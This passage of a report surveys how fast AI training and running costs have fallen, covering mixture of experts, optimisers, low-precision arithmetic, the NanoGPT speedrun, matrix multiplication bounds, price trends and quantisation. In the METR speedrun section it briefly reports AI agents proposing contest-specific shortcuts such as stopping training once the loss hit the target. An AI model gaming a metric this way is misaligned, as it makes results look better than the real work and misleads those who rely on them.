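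Ho thinks that scale dependence and better data both matter, but he isn't sure that either fully accounts for the numbers. He notes that Gundlach and colleagues' earlier results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, well below his own guess of 10-fold. Scale dependence also can't easily explain why models improved so much in the year before he wrote, when training compute hardly grew. He thinks better data is a more plausible explanation for that improvement.

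### If compute stopped growing

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a halt in compute growth would stop most of the kind of progress that trend studies have measured, because existing inventions would stop becoming more valuable. It could also make new inventions harder to find, since a method that helps only in large training runs may look useless in a small test. According to Josephson's article, Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts this is a serious obstacle, because researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and progress hasn't slowed even though very few training runs are done at the largest scale. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than outside researchers can afford.

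Forethought argues that scale dependence could also mean faster progress after a halt. Larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, and researchers have had little time to explore what works at the scale of the latest ones. The rate of progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide to how much is left to find at 10²⁷ FLOP. A single invention can also bring large gains with fixed compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer improved compute efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 budgets.

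If data is the main cause of the training gains, progress depends less directly on larger training runs. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that AI systems could automate much of the work of improving data, by changing it and testing the result. But most of the gains Patel and Han measured came from choosing better parts of the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much selection can achieve. Further progress would depend on new data from experts, models and practice tasks, which their experiment didn't cover.

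Byrnes expects little room for further improvement in the core of today's approach. He believes researchers usually get close to the best a given approach allows fairly quickly, and that a very large saving in compute would have to come from a different approach.

Ho also doubts that methods can improve extremely fast without more compute. He asks why no one has found huge savings at the current scale if they exist. He allows that AI systems might find savings that people haven't, and gives about a 15% chance of something like five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year once those systems take over the research.

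## How much training compute could methods known today still save?

At a budget of 10²² FLOP, a developer who still trained models the way most did in 2022 could probably cut compute about tenfold by switching to published methods. Most of the saving would come from mixture of experts and a little from a better optimiser. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K2, already uses both, so it has much less left to gain.

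### Sending each token to a few experts

In each layer of a Transformer, a feed-forward network follows the attention step and processes each token on its own. These networks hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of them with a router and many smaller networks, called experts. The router scores the experts for every token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores.

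Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to measure the compute-equivalent gain over "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Loss kept falling as they gave the router more experts to choose from while holding the operations per token fixed. The best models used only 0.8% of their experts for each token. Loss was lowest when each expert was about a sixth as wide as the model, and smaller experts did worse.

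The gain also grew with compute. From runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the researchers predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts. They tested this by comparing a mixture-of-experts model of 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, with a dense model of 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores, and by the 6ND formula it used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 3.7 × 10²² for the dense model. By the corrected Chinchilla law, a larger dense model trained on less text would have reached the same loss as this one with about a third less compute, though a different split between model size and training text might have helped the mixture-of-experts model as well.

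In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) had estimated much larger gains of about 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. Their models used 1/64 of their expert parameters for each token. For that fraction, Tian and colleagues' formula gives gains of only about 5.5-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The lower figures are safer because a matched pair of fairly large runs supports them. Krajewski and colleagues' largest model had about 58 million active parameters, and training it on the most text they used would have taken less than 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their fit also gives an unavoidable loss of 0.47, compared with 1.8 in the corrected Chinchilla law. Differences in text and tokenization could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

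Both teams agree that the gain from mixture of experts grows with scale. An earlier study had concluded that dense models would catch up as models got larger, but Krajewski and colleagues point out that it trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so the largest ones had too little text. When the amount of text grows with the model, the gap widens. As Forethought notes, Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a flat twofold gain, so they probably underestimated it.

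Routing itself takes compute, since the router has to score every expert. In one of Krajewski and colleagues' tests on GPUs, splitting each standard expert into 8 parts worked better than splitting it into 16, because the extra routing time outweighed the benefit of a finer choice of experts.

Kimi K2 already uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token. Tian and colleagues' formula implies that using 0.8% of experts per token instead of 3.1% would cut training compute by a further factor of about 1.7 at Kimi K2's training budget. The model would need about four times as many experts, all of which take up memory.

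### Better optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The standard one, AdamW, treats each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and divides it by their typical size, so that parameters with small gradients still change.

Muon, an optimizer released in 2024, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. The gradient for each matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of separate directions and Σ holds the gradient's strength in each. Muon replaces the gradient with an approximation of UVᵀ, which has equal strength in every direction, so a few strong directions can't dominate the update. Computing this approximation takes a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which add less than 10% to the work of each training step if implemented well.

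Papers have often reported that new optimisers train models twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals and tuned each of them carefully. Many earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate in those settings made a small model train almost twice as fast. Much of the new optimisers' reported advantage had come from comparing them with badly tuned AdamW.

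No other optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, Muon's average test score was no better than AdamW's (67.0 and 67.2). A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

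Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that badly chosen settings explain much of the decline. Tuning every setting on a large model takes too much compute, so researchers estimate the right values from smaller models. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly for model size, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the gain quickly disappeared as the models grew.

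Their explanation is plausible. Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their settings for the largest models, and the full search they describe as a check was for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been worse. Loss also falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can mean a 40% difference in estimated compute.

Muon also seems to keep its advantage over AdamW when developers train far past the Chinchilla ratio. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon at most of the ratios tested. But Wen and colleagues found that other matrix-based optimisers overtook Muon at eight or more times the Chinchilla ratio.

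Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was trained successfully with a version of Muon. It is unclear how much compute this saved, since measuring the savings would take a second run with AdamW. Researchers have since published many more variants, and *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists several designed to make large runs more stable or reduce communication between chips.

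### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Developers can also speed up each operation by storing numbers in fewer bits. Wen and colleagues, like many others, kept parameters in 32 bits and did much of the computation between layers in 16. The 32-bit copy is useful because each update is tiny compared with the parameter it changes, and would often be lost to rounding if the parameter were stored in fewer bits.

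Recent chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and some of the newest double the speed again at 4 bits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with most of the large matrix multiplications in 8 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so engineers give each small block of numbers its own scale and keep the most sensitive steps in higher precision.

Lower precision reduces the time and energy needed for training but not the number of FLOP, as Gundlach points out in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). Going from 16 bits to 4 could make training at most about four times as fast on suitable chips. The actual gain would be smaller, because some steps stay in higher precision and others are limited by how quickly data arrives from memory.

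### From 45 minutes to 85 seconds

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of small improvements adding up. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The main track limits models to about 124 million active parameters and requires everyone to use the same text, but contestants can change the model's design, the optimiser and the software.

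According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, training took about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. The 78th record, in March 2026, took 85.56 seconds. By April there were 82 records, and training was about 33 times as fast as at the start.

Gundlach asked Claude to sort the records by their main change and found that changes to the model's design had saved the most time. He also used AI to estimate how many operations each record took. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and everything else made training only about 1.1 times faster. The software was already fast when the contest began, so improving it further could save little time.

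The 33-fold gain in two years overstates how fast people invented new methods. METR found that the early contestants mostly used techniques that others had already developed. From the 19th record, in January 2025, to the 82nd, training time fell by 57%, about a twofold improvement a year, and no single change contributed more than 8%. Gundlach treats the starting recipe as roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Spread over the seven years from then to 2026, the 33-fold gain averages about 1.6-fold a year.

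Gundlach adds that the improvements also worked in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly less well. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of them probably won't work in much larger models. Contestants can also tune a method to suit this exact loss and model size. But some ideas do carry over, such as Muon, which was originally an entry in the speedrun.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

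Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, so a faster way to multiply matrices could save compute for almost any model. The usual method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices, because each of the n² numbers in the result is a sum of n products.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied recursively to blocks of larger matrices, his method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with a number of operations that grows as about n^2.81. Later methods lowered the power to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest power that any method can approach, called the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be 2.

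In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that a matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 (2.25) is achievable. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) then each gave an explicit algorithm that gets as close to 9/4 as one likes. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better and formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

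Maier (2026) explains the idea behind the second proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster method existed, it could be used to keep shrinking certain networks that check whether all the items in a list are different. The networks would eventually be smaller than the minimum size established by a separate proof, so no such method exists.

The exponent describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. The number itself is n^2.25 multiplied by some constant. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n^2.25 is 10⁹, a thousand times smaller than n³, so if that constant is more than 1,000, the usual method is still faster at this size. Pass writes that the constants in his algorithm are "enormous" and calls it "galactic", a common term for methods that would be faster only on impossibly large problems.

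If the constant were a million, for example, the new method would only save compute on matrices with more than 100 million rows and columns. A matrix of that size would have 10¹⁶ entries, ten thousand times as many as Kimi K2 has parameters. The earlier exponent of 2.371 already suggested a 330-fold saving for matrices of side 10,000, but it didn't make training faster. Maier also writes that the new result would not change practical computing.

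Strassen's original method is much closer to practical use. Each level of recursion saves an eighth of the remaining multiplications, so three levels save about a third. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) describes tests of a partial version on an Apple laptop chip, with matrices up to 16,384 on a side, and mentions effective versions for GPUs. The method saves a smaller share of the time than of the multiplications, because it needs extra additions and moves intermediate results through memory. The additions can also increase rounding errors, which is a particular problem with 8-bit numbers.

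Fast matrix multiplication saves almost nothing when a model generates one token at a time for one user. Fast methods save work by sharing it between many columns, but here the model multiplies each n × n matrix by a single column. That takes only n² multiplications, and the chip has to read all n² entries of the matrix anyway.

The new lower bound limits how much this approach could save. According to Maier, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that is 5 × 10⁸, so no method could cut the usual number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000. The bound doesn't limit savings from models that need fewer or smaller matrices.

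### How much hardware it takes to find a new method

The speedrun suggests that people can develop useful methods on modest hardware. Barnett (2025) studied this more broadly in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used to pre-train the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used for the paper that introduced each one.

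About half of the innovations would have been possible for researchers limited to the computing power of eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more total operations than GPT-2's training took. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight much older GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them took many chips.

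These figures leave out both unpublished failed experiments and later tests in larger models. Leaving out the later tests matters most for methods like mixture of experts, whose value grows with scale. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

Newer ideas also take more compute to develop. Barnett found that the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Chinchilla's training run.

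### AI systems that look for better methods

AI produced the proof that 9/4 is achievable, but it has made much smaller improvements to training itself. In July 2026, METR reported on tests in which AI agents tried to beat the 78th speedrun record. Each agent had five days, access to 32 H100s, and a budget of $10,000 to cover GPU time and its own running costs.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that remained when METR repeated the measurements. The two best models were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. Both came out before GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

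For comparison, METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work to make a 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. An agent that used the full $10,000 to gain 1.5% would have done so at a cost of about $6,700 per 1%. Agents were better value early on, and METR estimates that Opus 4.8 was better value than people for budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 for budgets up to about $2,300.

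The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human figure leaves out GPU costs, which made up 70% to 90% of the agents' spending in most runs. METR ignored these costs for people because the two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. The agents ran many more experiments. METR thinks a better setup would have made these experiments much cheaper, but doubts that it would have led to much larger improvements.

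The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". The best was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text. Some others were too specific to the contest, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached 3.28. METR's results come from one heavily optimised contest, where easy improvements are rare, and they don't cover people and AI working together.

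### Why the gains don't multiply

No developer could get anywhere near the saving of more than 100,000-fold that comes from multiplying the most favourable figures: 20-fold from mixture of experts, 1.4-fold from Muon, fourfold from 4-bit numbers and a thousandfold from matrix multiplication. The thousandfold figure leaves out the constant factor, and 4-bit numbers save time without reducing the number of operations.

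Even gains measured in training runs can overlap, as the combined Transformer components did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. For example, a mixture-of-experts model trains each expert on only some of the tokens in every batch, so it needs larger batches, as Tian and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size also affects which optimiser works best, so Muon's advantage may differ between dense and mixture-of-experts models. Experts also use smaller matrices, so fast matrix multiplication would save less.

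The remaining savings also depend on what a developer already uses. The sevenfold gain is relative to a dense model, and Muon's 1.4-fold gain is relative to AdamW, so a developer who already uses mixture of experts, Muon and 8-bit numbers can't get those gains again. Of the methods covered here, the main ones left would be sparser experts, which might cut compute by a factor of about 1.7, and 4-bit numbers, which could at most halve the time.

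## How fast has the cost of running a given ability fallen?

A developer trains a model once but runs it for every answer. Most researchers measure the cost of running models by picking a test score and tracking the lowest price at which anyone could reach it. Recent estimates of the yearly fall in cost range from less than 2-fold to 13-fold, partly because people use "cost" to mean different things.

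### Price, operations, tokens and parameters

The price of an answer is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. The price per token has to cover the computation, which is about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, and the company's profit. The total number of parameters also affects the price, because the hardware has to hold all of them in memory.

One measure of what it takes to run a model can fall while another rises. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to reach a score of roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. Similarly, Kimi K2 has almost six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than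 a fifth as many for each token.

Prices can also change when the computation doesn't. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% after launch, so the same answer cost a fifth as much but took just as many operations. The average price American businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, according to data from the spending platform Ramp. Ramp's chief economist attributed this partly to price cuts and partly to customers switching to simpler models.

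### Five to ten times cheaper a year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run whole tests. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it had used. Then they fitted

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score.

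The main results exclude any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one. Among the remaining models, the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), 11.7-fold on competition maths (5.3 to 25.9), and 4.7-fold on fixing real software bugs. The software estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval runs from a small rise in price to a 32-fold fall.

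The researchers next tried to isolate the part that came from better algorithms. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition between hosts should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. Dividing the fall in price for all models by the fall for open ones therefore gives an estimate of how much came from competition. The researchers then divided the fall for open models by the yearly fall in hardware prices.

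| Yearly factor | Science questions | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (first row divided by second) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder (second row divided by fourth) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining factor of about 3. This includes better data, distillation and mixture of experts. It also includes software that makes fuller use of a chip, which lowers the cost without removing any operations.

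The hardware step is the least certain. The factor of 1.4 comes from assuming that the cost of the same computing performance falls 30% a year, but the title of the cited source gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar. That would make the factor 1.3 and the remainder about 3.6. A larger error could go the other way, because newer chips have improved more at running models than at raw arithmetic. In a November 2026 estimate summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity ran about 1.8 times as much agent work. If the same had been true in 2024 and 2025, the remainder would be only about 1.8.

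The estimate depends even more on which models are included. Across all the open-weight models in the data, including those that earlier models had beaten, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, slower than hardware improved. Gundlach and colleagues think the makers of those models had other goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the 3-fold figure describes the best-value models on the market, not the typical new model.

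Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Someone who always uses the newest model could therefore pay more each year, even as older abilities get cheaper.

### Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price per token for reaching a given test score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The estimate did not account for how many tokens a model used. Reasoning models often have a low price per token but use many tokens, so the estimate could make them look cheaper than they were.

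*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) instead tracks the cost per question. For each date, it looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of maths, science and games such as chess. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), estimates that the cost has fallen by an average of about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). Costs fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year on maths and 7-fold to 10-fold on games.

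In their best-known example, the cost fell much faster than average. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year.

A fall that fast is typical only of new abilities. On average, the cost of achieving a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this may be because a company can briefly charge extra for something no rival offers.

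As with training compute, a single pair of models is weak evidence of the trend. If a new model matched a two-month-old one at 15% of the cost per task, the cost would fall about 90,000-fold in a year at that pace. The new model might do fewer operations per token, write fewer tokens or simply have a lower price, and we couldn't tell which from the cost per task alone.

### The average price fell much more slowly

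A buyer gets the thirteenfold saving only by switching to the cheapest adequate model each time one appears. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market, combining about 21,000 listed prices with an ability scale built from 4,605 test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given level of ability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold.

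Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so tracking each model's own price shows a fall of only 7% a year. The larger fall came from new models that were more capable than the old ones and cost about the same. Half of it happened in two months, when the data first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap between Zhu's estimate and Epoch AI's. Among models above the median ability of January 2025, even the lowest price per token fell just 1.6-fold a year. But Zhu's main index ignores the length of answers, so a model that solves a problem in a tenth of the tokens counts as no cheaper. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, and they covered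 only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest for some score. Zhu's work therefore can't confirm or refute the thirteenfold estimate.

### The Densing Law

Prices are of limited use to someone who wants to run a model at home, where the number of parameters largely decides whether it fits. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability models have for their size. They define a model's capability density as

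ρ = N̂ / N

where N is its number of parameters and N̂ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

To estimate N̂, the researchers trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on various amounts of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law that omits the term for unavoidable loss to the models' loss on the answers to test questions.

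Such small models mostly score no better than chance, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. They could then use the curve in reverse to convert any model's score into a loss, and convert that loss into the number of parameters the reference design would need to reach it when trained on a trillion tokens.

They did this for 29 open-weight models, using five tests of general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, the best models had reached about 3. The researchers fitted a line to the record densities,

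ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

with t in days and A about 0.007. The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.007, or about 99 days. An update published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 extended the data to April 2025 and gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, as Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law* reports. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall about 11-fold a year.

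Part of this comes from spending more compute on training. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. They note that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the corrected Chinchilla law, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would match one with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model's density would be almost 3 times as high without any new method, but it would take about 5 times as much compute to train.

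The researchers also infer that running costs fall as fast as density rises. They compared this with the price of models at least as good as GPT-3.5, which fell 267-fold in 20 months, from $20 to 7.5 cents per million tokens. Density would have grown about 67-fold in that time. The remaining factor of four could come from cheaper hardware, better software or lower profits.

### Do the tests flatter small models?

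Test scores probably overstate how fast the cost of running a given ability has fallen, though nobody knows by how much. Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers optimise too heavily for well-known tests. They excluded models that had further training after the main run, since that training may resemble the test questions, but many developers now put such material into the main run too. Epoch AI similarly notes that distilled models tend to do better on tests than their general ability would suggest.

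In Zhu's analysis, six of the tests behind the ability scale showed signs that newer models might have trained on their questions. Removing those tests left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but in one version of the analysis it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%. Suspect tests can therefore exaggerate how much models have improved even when they rank the models correctly.

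Newer models don't seem to need any fewer parameters than older ones to store obscure facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about topics such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. A model can't work out these answers by reasoning, and earlier experiments suggest that it can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Across 100 open-weight models, the share of correct answers at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Li calculates that it would have risen by 1.29 points a month if the Densing Law applied to facts.

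Li overstates this result by calling it a falsification of the law. The law's tests mostly involve reasoning, maths and code, and Li accepts that those skills fit into fewer parameters over time. Li also dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly but a stronger one didn't, which probably strengthened the link between size and score. The result still limits what we can infer from the law, because a small new model may reason as well as a large old one but know far less.

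### Why falling prices don't show how much room is left

A price may fall partly because it started high for reasons unrelated to algorithms. In the competition-maths figures, for example, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 2.5 a year to market competition alone. Prices can also be below cost, and one reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering AI companies' losses.

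The slower decline for older abilities doesn't necessarily mean that algorithms are approaching a limit. The same pattern would appear if companies charged a premium for new abilities until competitors forced them to drop it, even if algorithms could still improve a lot.

Epoch AI thinks there is likely a minimum number of parameters below which no amount of distillation will give a model strong general abilities as an agent. We couldn't tell from prices when developers had reached that minimum, because cheaper chips would keep pushing prices down.

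## How can a trained model answer with less computation and memory?

A trained model costs less to run if it needs less computation or less memory. Which saving matters more depends mainly on how many people share the chip it runs on.

### Why most of the chip sits idle

To write one token, a chip reads every active parameter from memory and does only two operations with each. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed:

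tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active parameters

A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. The RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's argument, reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory. It has to read the whole model to generate each token, so it can generate at most 62 tokens a second for one user. That takes about 10¹² FLOP/s, and the card can do 8.3 × 10¹³, so almost 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

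Data centres avoid this waste by using each parameter they read for many people's next tokens at once. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, describe the effect with a simple formula. For a model with N parameters of b bytes each, on a chip that reads β bytes and does F operations a second, one step for B people takes about

max(b × N / β, 2 × B × N / F)

seconds. The first term is the time for reading and the second is the time for arithmetic. They are equal when B = b × F / (2β), which is about 83 people for the RTX 4090 and 295 for an H100, assuming 16-bit parameters. Below that number, extra users hardly slow each other down.

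Some savings help at home but not in a busy data centre, where a model serves many users at once. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that storing parameters in about 4 bits made a typical matrix calculation 3.7 times as fast for one user, but no faster for 256 simultaneous users.

A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its parameters for each token but must store all of them. With 4-bit parameters, Kimi K2 would need to read about 16 gigabytes per token for a single user, but the machine would have to hold all 500 gigabytes, because the next token may need different experts.

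### Smaller models that learn from larger ones

A model with fewer parameters needs less arithmetic, less memory and less reading, so it is cheaper to run everywhere. Distillation makes small models more capable than they would otherwise be. In the classic version, the small model learns to match the large model's probabilities for every possible next token. Training lowers

Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the large model's probability for a token, q is the small model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Ordinary text gives only the token that came next, while the large model's probabilities also indicate which other tokens were plausible. Developers can also train the small model on text that the large one wrote.

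In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) compressed Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, from 3.44 to 0.52 gigabytes and trained the compressed version to match the original's probabilities. It solved 46.7% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition maths questions, compared with 91.2% for the original. They then trained it further on a mixture that included complete solutions written by the original model and by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which raised the score to 73.0% without increasing the file size. This second stage was also longer than the first and could change more of the model, so the solutions don't explain the whole gain.

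*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. Small models that learn from the largest ones improve as the largest ones do. The argument is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how much of the decline comes from distillation.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation rounds parameters so that each one takes fewer bits. The company PrismML has a one-bit format in which every parameter is either −1 or +1. Each group of 128 parameters shares a 16-bit scale, which the chip multiplies them by, so the format uses an average of 1 + 16/128, or 1.125, bits per parameter.

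Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models to find out how much this hurts. They found that a model trained with low-precision parameters behaves like a smaller model. In the Chinchilla law, N becomes

effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits per parameter and γ is a fitted constant. Going from 16 bits to 8 costs little, but each further bit costs more than the last.

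Maskey and colleagues fitted the same formula to a better rounding method and got γ = 3.32. They then trained three models, each with parameters that took up about 7.8 gigabytes. The effective sizes below come from their formula, counting the shared scales.

| | 16 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Effective parameters | 4.0 billion | 8.7 billion | 9.7 billion |
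| Exam questions (MMLU) | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| Writing code (HumanEval Instruct) | 26.2% | 36.0% | 42.7% |
| Tokens per second, one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |
| FLOP per token | 8 billion | 24 billion | 62 billion |

For a fixed amount of memory, many low-precision parameters are better than a few high-precision ones. But the one-bit model does almost eight times as much arithmetic per token as the 16-bit one, and takes almost eight times as much compute to train on the same amount of text. This kind of quantisation uses extra operations to save memory, which is worthwhile when most of the chip would otherwise be idle.

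Most people who run models at home round the weights of a finished model to fewer bits instead of training a new model. Rounding to 4 bits lowers quality fairly little. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured up to 3.9 times less memory and a typical drop of 3 to 5% in average scores in *EfficientLLM*. Quality falls quickly below 4 bits. In tests of a 35-billion-parameter model in *SHq* (2026), the average score fell from 64.3 to between 62.2 and 63.1 at 3 bits, depending on the method, and to 54.1 with the best method at 2 bits.

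Kumar and colleagues also found that rounding harms models more when they have been trained on more text, perhaps because their parameters hold more information. Beyond some point, training on more text makes the rounded model worse. This can be a problem for small models, which developers often train on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. The largest models in the study had only 1.7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain where that point lies for current models.

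Researchers disagree about the best number of bits per parameter, partly because they hold different things fixed. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) fixes the model's memory and finds that the best number falls as training compute grows. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) fixes the compute budget and finds that the best precision is higher for larger budgets. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) argues that information is lost below about 3.5 to 4 bits, and notes that Apple's on-device model averages 3.7. But its own method uses more parameters at about 1.8 bits each, which agrees with Maskey and colleagues' results.

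### A 27-billion-parameter model in 3.9 gigabytes

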